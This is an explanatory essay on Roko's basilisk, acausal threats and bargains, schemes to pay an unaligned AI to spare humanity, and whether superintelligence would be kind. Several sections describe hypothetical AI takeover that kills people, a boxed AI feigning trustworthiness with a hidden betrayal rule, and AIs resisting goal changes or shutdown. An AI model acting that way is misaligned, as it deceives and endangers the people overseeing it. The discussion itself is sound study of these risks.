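- An AI might despise people who give in to threats. William James made a similar objection to Pascal, suggesting that God might not reward people who believe for such mercenary reasons.

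The first two would be trying to influence people who predict them, so they face the same obstacles as the basilisk. AM acts out of hatred and doesn't need anyone to predict it. But if it torments helpers and non-helpers alike, it doesn't affect her choice, because neither option avoids the torment. AM counts toward b only to the extent that it would treat its makers worse than everyone else.

### Is one kind of AI more likely than the other?

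In Pascal's wager, rival gods cancel out easily because all the rewards are infinite, but finite punishments cancel out only if a and b are equal. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging* that an AI facing the mugger's threat would let tiny differences between tiny probabilities outweigh everything else. If H were a trillion, helping would be better even if a exceeded b by only slightly more than one in a trillion. RationalWiki says we have no reason to think one hypothetical AI is much more likely than the other, but with stakes this large, even a very small difference would matter.

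Defenders of the threat can argue that an AI is more likely to punish people who didn't help it than people who did. Any AI that exists does so because people helped create it, and almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI exists to pursue it. That help should therefore serve the goals of more AIs than it hinders. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* adds that the AI would come from our own planet, within a few decades of our thinking about it, and would have causal ties to us. This makes the AI more believable than a mugger with magic powers. But AIs that punished helpers would come from the same planet, and perhaps from the same companies, so they become more believable too.

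An AI that owes its existence to helpers has at most a reason to be grateful to them, which doesn't imply that it would punish everyone else. People also help particular projects, and a donation that makes one company's AI more likely to come first makes a rival's AI less likely to. A donor who was trying to avoid punishment would have to know which AI would come first.

A stronger reason for thinking a is bigger is that builders, to protect themselves, would take particular care to remove any tendency to punish builders. But they would presumably also want to remove any tendency to punish their families and neighbours, most of whom haven't helped, and an AI that tortures anyone has probably escaped its builders' control. This reason might still make a somewhat larger than b, but that wouldn't show that she should help. Even if b were zero, a would have to be above 1% in the example, which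 is the condition the argument started with.

Some of Pascal's defenders answer the many-gods objection by appealing to tradition or simplicity. Jeff Jordan would dismiss outlandish gods that no tradition supports, and Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis. Neither reply gives the basilisk argument much support, because the only tradition behind it is some years of online retellings, and the simplest AI with a given goal has no special rule for punishing people over the past.

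James Franklin defends Pascal by pointing out that his audience, men of the world in Paris, took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka replies that these men also knew of Judaism, Islam, paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily imagine more religions. Someone who has heard only about Roko's AI can likewise think of alternatives in a few minutes, though she may feel that she has to choose between believing in it and believing in nothing.

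Interstice, a LessWrong user, argued that so many possible AIs would be competing for influence over people that nobody could make an informed decision to obey one of them, especially since the others would have an incentive to punish obedience. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* answers that AIs able to compete in this way should also be able to cooperate. Even if they could, they might agree to make no threats at all, so that they wouldn't have to punish anyone. To know whether to help, a person would have to predict both what each AI wanted and what the AIs would agree on.

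### Helping can make the punishing AI more likely

The AI has a reason to threaten someone only if that person's help would make the AI more likely to exist, or to exist sooner. In that case, helping puts other people at greater risk.

If a is 0.02 and b is 0.005, helping improves her expected result by 0.5. Suppose a million other people have foreseen the AI and won't help it. If her help raises the chance of the punishing AI by d, their combined expected loss rises by d × 1,000,000 × 100. This exceeds her gain if d is greater than 1 in 200 million. A small donation might not raise the chance that much, but an important contribution to AI research could easily put others at far more risk than the contributor avoids.

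The philosopher Terence Penelhum objected to Pascal's wager, arguing that condemning honest non-believers would be immoral and that anyone who adopted the belief would be complicit in it. His objection is more serious with AI, because someone who helps the AI adds to the danger they are trying to escape. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* concludes that a rational person who already knew the argument well would speed up AI progress, and suggests that an AI safety researcher could consider resigning. Following that advice could make every kind of dangerous AI more likely, including the kinds that punish helpers, and could harm people who have never heard of the basilisk.

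Now suppose that a punishing AI can exist only if people who fear it help to build it, and that there are 1,001 such people. Each person who helps raises its chance of existing by 0.002 percentage points. If k of the other 1,000 people help, someone who refuses expects to lose 100 × 0.00002 × k, or 0.002k. Someone who helps loses 1, so helping is better only if more than 500 of the others help. Nobody loses anything if everyone refuses, but if everyone helps, each person loses 1 and the AI has about a 2% chance of existing.

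The same post compares the position of people who know about the basilisk to a prisoner's dilemma in which fear forces them to give in. The comparison doesn't fit this example, because here giving in is better only if most of the others give in too. Anyone who can trust the others to refuse can also refuse without making a sacrifice.

Many people work on AI for money or out of curiosity, so people who fear a punishing AI can't reduce the chance of one to zero by refusing to help build it. But most of the others aren't trying to build an AI that punishes anyone. Much of the effort behind such an AI might come from people who want to please it.

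### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

The many-gods objection is less decisive when H is enormous, because the expected benefit of helping can then outweigh the loss even if a is only slightly larger than b. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that he had no satisfactory solution to the mugging. Giving the threat a probability of exactly zero would avoid the problem, as it does for a strict atheist faced with Pascal's wager. But an AI that punishes people is logically possible, so it is hard to justify certainty that none will ever exist.

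One response is to limit how much any outcome can count against an action. Bostrom's Pascal can't do this because he has already said that his utility function is unbounded. If the worst possible outcome counts as −100,000, a threat can't justify helping unless a − b is above 1 in 100,000. But extra suffering then hardly counts once an outcome is close to the limit. Suppose a thousand years of torture counts as −99,000. A woman should then prefer a 98.9% chance of a million years of torture, with a 1.1% chance of going free, to a certain thousand years, because the gamble's expected loss is at most 98,900.

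She could instead ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) suggests a principled reason for doing so, that very small probabilities violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but acknowledges that the threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary. Suppose it is one in a million, and there are twenty possible kinds of punishing AI, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of existing. She would ignore them if she considered each separately, but not if she considered them together, because the chance that one of them will exist is 1 in 100,000. The rule can also be dangerous when many people follow it. If eight billion people each ignored a 1 in 2 million risk of death, about 4,000 of them would die.

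An AI might protect itself from blackmail by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that makes giving in to blackmail enormously bad by its own standards and convinces potential blackmailers that it has done so. People can't rewrite their values like this. A modest penalty for giving in would have the same weakness as Schwarz's remedy of pride, while with an unlimited penalty the AI would let any disaster happen rather than meet a trivial demand.

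A person can also become more sceptical as a threat gets bigger, as Bostrom's Pascal did at first. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.5% chance of a punishment of 100, a 0.05% chance of a punishment of 1,000, and so on. Each threat then has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than she would lose by helping, so making the punishment worse never persuades her. This is reasonable up to a point, because a storyteller can exaggerate a punishment without limit, while an AI that wanted to influence people would gain nothing from punishing them more harshly than it needed to.

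It is harder to defend, as a general rule, the claim that larger threats are less likely. Yudkowsky's enormous number has a short description, so the usual preference for simple hypotheses doesn't make the mugger's threat improbable enough. One could also treat hypotheses as less likely if they require a huge amount of computation, but Yudkowsky asked whether that would mean having to believe that the galaxies are just tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less computation. The economist Robin Hanson suggested being sceptical of anyone who claims power over vast numbers of people. That works against the mugger, but the basilisk can frighten someone by threatening her alone. She can still reasonably think that a longer or crueller punishment is less likely, because fewer of the AIs that people might build would inflict it.

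## Could the same reasoning give an AI grounds to reward or spare people?

An AI that wanted to exist sooner could also attract help through a policy of rewarding everyone who helped and leaving everyone else alone. As with the threat, it would send no message. If the reward is worth R times what an anticipator loses by helping, she should help whenever doing so gives her a better than 1 in R chance of getting it.

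### When a promise is cheaper than a threat

An AI that threatens people has to punish those who don't help, while one that promises rewards has to give them to those who do, so which policy suits it better depends on how many people help. Suppose rewarding someone lowers the AI's payoff by 1, just as punishing someone does, and either policy raises the share of people who help from 25% to 30%. Among a thousand people, that means 50 extra helpers, worth 500 to the AI. If it has made threats, it must punish 700 people and ends up 200 worse off, whereas if it has promised rewards, it must reward 300 and ends up 200 better off.

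The next table applies the same five-percentage-point increase to different starting shares. The last two columns give each policy's value to the AI per person.

| Help without the policy | Help with the policy | Punishing non-helpers | Rewarding helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| 25% | 30% | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 45% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 90% | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Promises are the better policy when fewer than half of the people help, because the AI would have fewer people to reward than it would otherwise have to punish. Threats are better when more than half help, and a threat that worked on everyone would leave nobody to punish. But most people who have heard of a possible future AI do nothing to bring it about, so an AI in the position Roko imagined would usually do better with rewards. The comparison changes if one policy uses more resources per person or persuades more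 people than the other.

Rewards can also fail because the AI is too generous. A benevolent AI would count anyone's happiness as a gain, so it would be as willing to reward people who didn't help as people who did. If a person foresees that everyone will get the reward, the reward gives her no reason to help.

### Would it keep the promise?

Once the AI exists, it already has the 10 that her help was worth, and rewarding her would reduce this to 9. An AI that follows CDT therefore doesn't reward her, and neither does one that follows EDT and knows what she did.

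Updateless theories support keeping a promise more clearly than they support carrying out a threat. The AI would be like the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, since it would reward only people who had already helped it. TDT might also favour rewarding them, as it favours paying the driver who rescued the traveller.

As with a threat, the AI gains nothing by following through if her expectations don't depend on what it would really do. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the FDT paper, made this point in 2022 when arguing against the common idea that followers of logical decision theories are friendly by nature. They cooperate when doing so gets them more of what they want. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, such an agent defects, because the rock will cooperate whatever the agent does. An anticipator who helps out of blind optimism is like the rock, because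 she helps whether or not the AI would reward her.

### Accepting offers and refusing threats

Someone could have a policy of accepting beneficial acausal trades and ignoring acausal threats. If AIs could foresee this, they would gain by promising her rewards but not by threatening her. Soares expects followers of logical decision theories to behave in roughly this way. But to apply the policy, she needs to tell trades from threats, and that depends on what she compares the AI's treatment of her with.

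Suppose an AI would give everyone a comfortable life, worth 50 to each of them, if nobody could foresee what it would do. Because people can foresee it, the AI decides to give the comfortable life only to those who helped. An anticipator gets 50 − 1 = 49 if she helps and 0 if she doesn't. This is an offer of 50 compared with a world in which the AI never existed, but a threat to take 50 away compared with how the AI would otherwise have treated her. Her payoffs are the same under either description, so they don't settle whether she should accept.

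Soares describes a threat as a commitment to make someone worse off, at a loss to oneself, to change their behaviour. This suggests comparing the AI's policy with what it would have done if it had no hope of influencing her. By that standard, withholding the comfortable life is a threat. But she would have to predict how the AI would behave in a situation that never arises, which is even harder than predicting what it will do. An AI built to give people nothing could also present ordinary decency as a reward.

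Comparing the policy with a world without the AI is simpler, but it lets the AI withhold almost anything and call the result an offer. She could instead ask what the AI owes her, but then she and the AI would have to agree about what is fair, and Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war because they disagreed about that.

### Promising an AI something for sparing people

People might also make promises that an AI predicts. The AI in these proposals usually wants something unrelated to people, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would kill them only because they were in its way. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted on the SL4 message board in 2007. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later discussed a version called *anthropic capture*, in which an AI that thinks it may be in a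 simulation tries to please whoever is running it.

Matolcsi turned this into a detailed plan. It assumes that some civilisations build a superintelligence that shares their goals and go on to control a large part of the universe. They would then spend a small fraction of their resources as follows:

1. They simulate many worlds that are about to build powerful AI, accurately enough that a young AI can't tell it is in a simulation.
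2. When an AI in one of these worlds seizes power, they watch what it does.
3. They approve if it prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI and then changes its own code so that it will never harm the humans, who must be free to live on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
4. If it does all this, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the most it can hope for is a server to run on.

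An AI that has really taken over the Earth can't tell whether its world is real or simulated. Sparing humanity loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated.

Suppose half of all civilisations keep control of their AI, and each of these runs two simulations. Out of 100 civilisations, 50 lose control to a real AI, and the other 50 run 100 simulations between them. Of the 150 AIs that seize power, 100 are simulated, so each has a 2/3 chance of being in a simulation. An AI that spares humanity therefore gains 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 1, or about 6.3 planets on average.

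Here the person who foresees the AI is the one making a promise, and writing about the plan could help by giving an AI that reads it some evidence that civilisations like ours include people who would carry it out. Matolcsi says providing this evidence was his main reason for writing. He proposes giving the AI ten planets for leaving people alone, less in proportion to how many it killed while taking over, and two planets if it permanently left at least some people alive and free.

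### What sparing humanity might really cost

Losing time may matter more to the AI than losing one planet. The fastest way to send probes into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would kill everyone on it. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes permanently unreachable each year as space expands. Allowing for alien civilisations that might also be expanding, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the reachable resources.

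That is far more than ten planets, but successful civilisations could still provide it. If half of all civilisations succeed, each successful one has to compensate one AI for the delay, which takes slightly more than one part in 100 million of its resources. If one in ten succeeds, each has nine AIs to compensate, which takes about one part in 11 million. If one in a hundred succeeds, it takes about one part in a million.

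The plan offers much less protection during the takeover. An AI racing against rivals might use weapons of mass destruction because they were the quickest way to win, and accept a smaller reward afterwards. Matolcsi also admits that an AI might not take the simulation argument seriously, as many shrewd people don't.

### Does it matter how many simulations there are?

If only one civilisation in a hundred succeeds and each success pays for two simulations, the payments come to 20 planets, while the 99 real AIs would give up 99. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all these worlds would refuse. It would accept if each successful civilisation ran ten simulations and paid out 100 planets in total. It would also accept if each ran a single simulation and paid 100 planets for it. For an AI like this, the condition is

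successes × simulations per success × payment > failures × loss from sparing people

The number of simulations matters only because it affects the total reward. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares argued that the simulations therefore added nothing, and that the plan was really a trade between worlds where people succeed and worlds where they fail. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who largely supported the plan, agreed that this was true for AIs with a sensible decision theory. A civilisation that could accurately predict such an AI in some other way wouldn't need to simulate it.

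Matolcsi wanted to keep the simulations because the first AI to take over might not reason so well. An AI that follows CDT has no reason to spare anyone for the sake of payments in a world it can't affect. But if it might be in a simulation, sparing people might cause its simulators to pay it, so even CDT can favour sparing them, just as Neal argued that CDT can favour taking one box. Greenblatt worried that anyone able to run simulations could exploit an AI that reasoned like this, and that humanity would be only one of many bidders for what the AI owned.

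The simulations might also amount to a threat. Matolcsi wants every AI to be better off for having been created, partly so that his offer isn't a threat. For an AI that cares only about its own survival, he suggests a 100% chance of survival if it hands power to a successor that shares human goals, 50% if it merely spares people, and at most 25% if it harms them unnecessarily. Even a 25% chance is better than never having existed, but an AI that would otherwise be left to run would face at least a 75% chance of being switched off for harming people unnecessarily. Soares thinks that an AI that cares about its own experiences, added up over all its copies, should see such simulations as a threat and ignore them.

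### Could the AI pretend to be trustworthy?

Soares's 2022 argument dealt mainly with a more direct bargain, in which people have an AI locked in a box and hope to trade its freedom for half the universe. They read its code, understand only part of it, and guess that there is a 50% chance the AI will keep its side of the deal. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which is better than they expect from the next AI, so they let it out. They would also have let out a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so the AI gains nothing by handing over half the universe and keeps all of it.

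An AI would have every reason to look trustworthy. It might even have a hidden rule to cooperate only with those able to read the rule. It would then cooperate with another superintelligence, which could find the rule, but betray people, who would miss it. Soares adds that people who understood an AI well enough to rule this out could probably use that knowledge to build one that shared their goals, so they wouldn't need to bargain.

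This is a convincing objection to releasing an AI in the hope of gratitude, but Matolcsi's plan doesn't require anyone to trust the AI. The simulators watch what it does, have their own superintelligence check its new code, and reward it only afterwards. Soares also argued that an AI would know when it had reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could build. Matolcsi accepts this for people with present technology, but he thinks a civilisation that controlled galaxies could fool a young AI, if necessary by using a real planet surrounded by fake stars.

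### Could someone else outbid humanity?

Soares asked why an AI should expect simulators to reward kindness to humans rather than skill at pursuing its own goals or a willingness to make corkscrews. Countless agents might want something from the AI, and humanity's successors would have to offer it more than the others. For example, an AI elsewhere might offer to turn two planets into paperclips if the first AI turned one into staples.

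Matolcsi replies that few others have much reason to give up a lot for the Earth. An AI that values every planet equally won't give up ten to gain one, whereas many people would gladly do so to save their families. He also thinks that an AI wondering who would simulate the moment when humans lose control would think first of humanity's descendants.

Aliens might want humans for reasons of their own. Soares thinks an AI might record people's brains as it killed them, in case it later met aliens willing to buy the records. Some buyers might be kind and give the copies a good life, but he expects the outcome to be strange more often than nice. Greenblatt pointed out that an AI could sell copies of the same mind to several buyers, so selling to a strange buyer wouldn't necessarily rule out selling to a kind one. Wei Dai, the inventor of UDT, noted that aliens who cared about physical continuity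 might pay for people to stay alive in their own bodies, but that aliens with a frightening morality could also be bidding.

### Are there enough survivors to pay?

Soares also doubted that the worlds that succeed would have the resources to rescue those that fail. On the many-worlds interpretation, someone who estimates a 20% chance of success may not know whether the problem is easy, in which case nearly all branches starting from today succeed, or hard, in which case nearly all fail. The estimate therefore doesn't imply that 20% of branches succeed. If success in a hard world would take the equivalent of 75 lucky coin tosses, only one branch in 2⁷⁵ (about 4 × 10²²) would survive. Soares calculated that, even by spending everything they had, the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for each failed branch.

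Greenblatt answered with an example. Suppose Soares's birth lowered the risk of an AI takeover by one in 10 billion and depended on a random quantum event about 35 years ago. Then very small changes in the past can alter the chance of success by far more than one in 2⁷⁵. An extra week of his work, which might depend on whether he caught a cold, would change it by about one in 10 trillion. Matolcsi added that if success were so insensitive to small events, Soares would do more good by buying malaria nets. Soares replied that an outcome can be fixed by physics and still be worth working for while nobody knows what it is. He also said he had meant 2⁷⁵ as the point at which survivors would have too little to trade for a star, not as an estimate.

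Even the more hopeful figures may not give an AI enough reason to spare people. If one branch in 10 billion survived and gave everything it had to the AIs in the others, each AI would receive about one ten-billionth of a universe. That would easily make up for the loss of a planet, but it is only a hundredth of what the AI might lose from a year's delay.

Going further back in history gives more survivors, because different people are born and events take a different course. But those survivors are less closely related to us and have many more failed worlds to rescue. They also can't easily work out which worlds failed or what the AIs there wanted. Soares at first thought this last difficulty was fatal, because survivors would waste nearly all of what they offered on AIs that never existed.

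Suppose there are a thousand equally common kinds of AI, and each successful civilisation picks one kind at random to simulate and reward. An AI that wants gold obelisks then gets only one reward in a thousand, but it is also only one of a thousand kinds of real AI, so the bargain is as good for it as if there were only one kind. Soares conceded that his argument was wrong after he and Matolcsi discussed a bet on the question. He still thought the plan amounted to selling people to aliens, but accepted that more than a negligible share of the buyers might be acting on a bargain.

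### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt proposed that civilisations could insure one another. In his example, three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and the people on each would give up as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any planet that succeeds will pay the AIs on the others to spare their makers. The agreement lowers the risk of death for the people on each planet from 50% to 12.5% (0.5³), because they die only if all three planets fail.

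The planets don't need to exchange messages if each can predict that the others would keep the agreement. But the insurance works only to the extent that the planets succeed or fail independently. If the problem is so hard that all three are bound to fail together, the chance of dying is still 50%. Soares thought failures would be strongly correlated and premiums high. Greenblatt replied that even in bad cases, more than 0.1% of civilisations like ours would probably succeed. If 0.1% did, each would have 999 others to rescue. At a hundred-millionth of a universe per rescue, that would take about one part in 100,000 of its resources, well below the thousandth that the people in his example would give up.

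Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with an enormous tumour who wants to join an insurance pool. He argued that competent civilisations have no reason to let humanity in, because they can see that they aren't in the same position. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to sign up when he was ten, and that civilisations should likewise honour the deal they would have made before they knew how competent they were.

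This resembles counterfactual mugging, except that a fact about one's own competence replaces the coin. Soares thought the two cases differed because an agent can easily make a decision without using a distant digit of pi, but a civilisation can hardly decide whether a contract is wise without using its own competence. He thought the insurance was like a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. Greenblatt didn't think anyone needed to be fooled, because by Soares's own estimate humanity had some chance of being among those who pay.

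### Would people keep their side of the bargain?

The successful civilisation would be tempted to break its promise, just as an AI that had promised a reward would be. By the time it can keep the promise, its own people are safe, and giving away planets will not benefit them further. Dai doubted that anyone could make a binding commitment today. He compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever became rich, which he would ignore as an adult.

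Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honour such a vow if it took only one hundred-millionth of his fortune. Dai wasn't persuaded, because a future person who valued every extra planet equally might not consider even that fraction trivial. Dai also said he no longer fully endorsed UDT, though he still preferred it to any other specific theory he knew. If future people do follow something like UDT, he thinks they will do so because they judge it right, not because someone in the past promised they would.

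An AI could accept an offer without being certain that people will honour it. If it thinks there is an even chance they will, an offer of ten planets is worth five to it, and it would still accept in the example where half of all civilisations succeed. Halving the value matters when success is rare and the survivors are already giving as much as they can. After reading the comments, Matolcsi weakened his promise, saying he would support the plan if he lived to see humanity succeed and nobody had found a serious reason against it.

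Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned whether the bargain would be the best use of the planets. A civilisation that wanted more people to live could recreate the Earth in its own universe, probably with fewer resources than it would have to offer distant AIs to spare theirs. He regarded the bargain as a way for people who succeed to share their success with others, which doesn't make success more likely. Matolcsi doesn't claim that it does. He values saving the people who would otherwise die, even if using the planets differently would produce more total happiness.

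### Would such agents come to share moral rules?

Some writers have suggested that agents who bargain in this way would end up with something like a common morality. The blogger Scott Alexander made the argument half-jokingly on April Fools' Day 2018. In his example, two superintelligences are about to fight over a galaxy, and both know that one has a 60% chance of winning. They could avoid the war by replacing themselves with a single AI that gives 60% weight to the likely winner's goals and 40% to the other's. Alexander called this a values handshake. He then imagined superintelligences in separate universes predicting one another and making the same kind of bargain, until all of them served one combined set of goals.

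This kind of bargaining would give nothing to people who have no power. Alexander suggested that the superintelligences might still weigh weaker parties generously, as each would have wanted before it knew how powerful it would be. Together they would act as one agent that tries to maximise everyone's total welfare, which is what utilitarians think morality requires. That agent might reward people who behaved well by simulating them after they died.

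The argument relies on the AIs setting aside what they know about their own strength. Updateless theories allow an agent to do this, but don't specify how much knowledge it should set aside. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has wondered whether he should reason from what he knew in 2012, or from a point before he knew his own values, or even basic arithmetic. An AI that reasons from what it knew when it became powerful has no reason to include weaker agents' goals. The combined goals could also be unpleasant for people. If most superintelligences wanted things like paperclips, a fair average of their goals would mostly favor making such things.

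The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a less sweeping argument in 2023, that agents who can't communicate would seldom simulate each other in detail and would instead reason about which norms a great many societies could accept. Respect for other agents' boundaries is one of his main candidates. On this view, someone who wants to get along with distant agents should mostly behave decently and has little need to work out private bargains with them.

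That makes the reasoning much easier for a human to follow, but norms that powerful agents accept among themselves needn't protect anyone else. People have rules against trespassing, for example, but still build houses on anthills. Yudkowsky has similarly said that advanced agents with a logical decision theory would coordinate well with each other but less well with humans.

A 2025 proposal called karma tests is meant to give even the most powerful AI a reason to be kind to the weak. An AI might conclude that no human-like civilisation could have succeeded, so none is simulating it. To prevent this, the simulators would edit the minds of simulated AIs so that they reasoned wrongly about mathematics and logic without noticing. Each simulated AI would believe that nothing more powerful than itself could exist, and the simulators would give more to those that treated weaker beings well. The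 simulators would avoid harsh punishments because they might be undergoing such a test themselves.

This answers the objection that success is too rare, because an AI that suspects simulators have edited its reasoning can no longer rely on its own proof that nobody is watching. But such an AI has equal reason to doubt the argument for being kind. The simulators might have edited that argument too, and might reward whatever the AI would otherwise have rejected.

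## Should kindness, hostility or indifference be the default expectation?

Karma tests and bargains are meant for AIs that don't already want to treat people well. People who wonder how a future AI might treat them usually have no specific evidence about that AI, so they need a *default expectation*, an assumption to start from until they learn more. They might expect kindness (the AI wants people to do well for their own sake), hostility (it wants them to suffer or die) or indifference (it doesn't care what happens to them).

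These are claims about the AI's *final goals*, the things it wants for their own sake. Much of its behaviour will be *instrumental*, a means to something else. An AI that wants only paperclips, and is indifferent to its owners, might cure their illnesses while they can still switch it off, then kill them once it can safely use their land for factories.

None of the three defaults leads directly to Roko's argument. A hostile AI might torture people who ignored it, but it has no obvious reason to spare those who helped. An indifferent AI would punish non-helpers only if it gained more than it lost from the policy. Roko's AI is benevolent but still punishes people, even some who gave part of their income to the cause.

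### Could a good AI punish anyone?

Yudkowsky put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping at roughly zero. He objected to calling an AI that did this friendly, or even utilitarian, because torture and blackmail go against common human values. In his 2010 reply to Roko, he suggested that a friendly AI would probably cancel out whatever real blackmail had moved people to do, so that no superintelligence would gain anything by blackmailing them. He later imagined that a wiser society might teach its children to destroy agents that threaten to do the reverse of what others want, but never to treat those agents that way in return.

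In his original post, Roko called the punishment "oh-so-very utilitarian". One LessWrong commenter replied that this worry hardly needs acausal trade, since a utilitarian AI would do many other terrible things for the greater good. A comment on LessWrong's account of the episode gives an example. Suppose self-driving cars would halve the number of traffic deaths, which is about 1.25 million a year. If some people resisted the change, why wouldn't a utilitarian AI kill 100,000 of them a year to save more than 600,000 others?

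Most people would want a good AI to respect rights, but whether it would threaten people depends on how it respects them. Suppose it treats each unjust punishment as being as bad as 1,000 deaths. If threatening a thousand donors would bring it into existence a day sooner, it would save about 150,000 lives, or 150 per donor, so it wouldn't make the threat. If the threat would bring it into existence a month sooner, it would save about 4,500 lives per donor, so it would make the threat. A bigger penalty would only increase the number of lives needed to justify the threat. Robert Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem, also described *side constraints*, rules that forbid an act whatever its benefits. An AI with a side constraint against torturing innocent people would leave the donors alone however many lives were at stake.

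A good AI might still punish some people. Courts fine and imprison people partly to deter others, and few people think this makes courts evil. But courts are supposed to punish people for breaking an announced law, and in proportion to the offence. Roko's donors kept their own money and broke no published rule, so an AI could accept punishment in general and still think it plainly unjust to punish them.

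The hardest case is an AI whose rules allow exceptions in an emergency. Many people think it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save five others, but are less sure when the alternative is human extinction. Roko's passage is mostly about preventing that kind of disaster, so such an exception might permit punishment, provided the AI had good reason to think that the threat had prevented the disaster. News that an AI would torture its own donors might well turn people against building it, so a careful utilitarian could easily reach the same conclusion as Yudkowsky.

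His estimate also assumes that the designers succeed. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, question whether AIs should follow human preferences at all, given that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Many other people think that free riders deserve to suffer, and an AI that copied what people want might copy this too. CEV tries to avoid the problem by idealising people's wishes, but nobody has shown that this would remove cruelty, or that anyone could build an AI to follow the result.

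### Does intelligence make an agent kinder?

Some people expect a superintelligence to be good however people build it. They argue that if there are moral truths, a much cleverer mind should be better at discovering them, as it would be at discovering mathematical truths. A related view is that human values have causes that could also operate elsewhere. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge objects to treating human values as an arbitrary set of bits.

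The usual reply is that knowing what is right differs from wanting to do it. An anthropologist can learn exactly which foods a religion forbids and go on eating them. An AI might likewise predict perfectly which acts people would call cruel, but ignore this in its decisions except when it needed their approval. *Not just for therapy chatbots* similarly argues that compassion, including an emotional component, is a key part of morality in both humans and AIs. If so, better reasoning alone wouldn't make an AI moral.

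Reflection could make an agent less protective of the people around it. Oliver Habryka doubts that kindness would survive very large improvements in reasoning. An AI that began by caring about existing creatures might decide that this was favouritism and give equal weight to all the minds it could create instead. He thinks he would more likely than not reach this view himself. Such an AI might replace humanity with minds it considered happier, out of sincere altruism.

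### Why an indifferent AI could still be dangerous

Nick Bostrom challenged the idea that intelligence brings kindness with his *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could want to cure cancer, make paperclips or count blades of grass. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not how likely they are.

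A second idea, *instrumental convergence*, explains why goals that have nothing to do with people could still be bad for them. Agents with very different final goals often want the same means. An AI that makes paperclips and an AI that proves theorems both do better if they keep running, prevent others from changing their goals, and get more energy and materials. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe the usual worry in similar terms, writing that some of the goals a superhuman AI might pursue would require destroying humanity, intentionally or by accident.

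In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares explains how an AI that is indifferent to people might still kill them. It could burn living things for energy to get its work done faster. If it left them alone and built collectors around the sun instead, the Earth would freeze. People might also build a second superintelligence to compete with it, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all forever. He answers the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows by pointing out that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses are alive because some people like them.

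None of these reasons depends on what anyone did before the AI existed. The AI would need the sunlight that falls on a generous donor's house as much as the sunlight that falls on her neighbour's. In the example with four numbers, suppose the AI kills everybody, and this is as bad as being punished. A person who helped gets −101 and a person who didn't gets −100, so someone who expects this has no selfish reason to help. Revenge would use some of the AI's resources without getting it more of anything it wants. An indifferent AI would therefore neglect people or push them aside regardless of their history.

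### How much kindness would be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that an AI that cared only slightly about people might still let them live, if sparing them used very few resources. He considers a scenario in which *misaligned* AIs, whose goals seriously conflict with their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power. If they had no motive to keep people alive, he thinks everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth that boiled the oceans or took the planet apart. But keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people only as *uploads*, digital copies of their minds, might use closer to a trillionth.

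Paul Christiano had used similar figures in a reply to Soares, pointing out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in. In a later exchange he argued that humans give more than a millionth of their resources to satisfying the wishes of weaker creatures, so it would be strange to be confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth. There was little selection pressure against such a small concern in humans, and training might not remove it from an AI either. Developers also train AIs to seem kind and to imitate people, who are sometimes kind.

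Yudkowsky thinks human kindness resulted from a series of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, for example, and used empathy to predict one another. He sees almost no chance that machine learning would repeat the process. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same accidents, arguing that if ten separate things made humans kinder, some other process could easily contain a few of its own. He took more seriously the counterargument that evolution shaped human motives before people were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it grows more capable. That training would eventually remove any kindness that regularly lost the AI rewards.

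Soares mainly doubts that an AI's kindness would take a form people could live with. In *Niceness is unnatural* he argues that human niceness is full of particular details, which a very different mind would fill in differently. He imagines an AI that spends a trillionth of its resources granting people's wishes, and all but the most careful people ruin themselves. He suspects that humans who met a young alien species would try to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. Christiano replied that most people would stop and try something else if they saw that their help horrified the aliens. By the end of the exchange, Soares found it somewhat more plausible that an AI would keep people alive and warp them to suit itself.

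### A fraction of everything or a whole galaxy?

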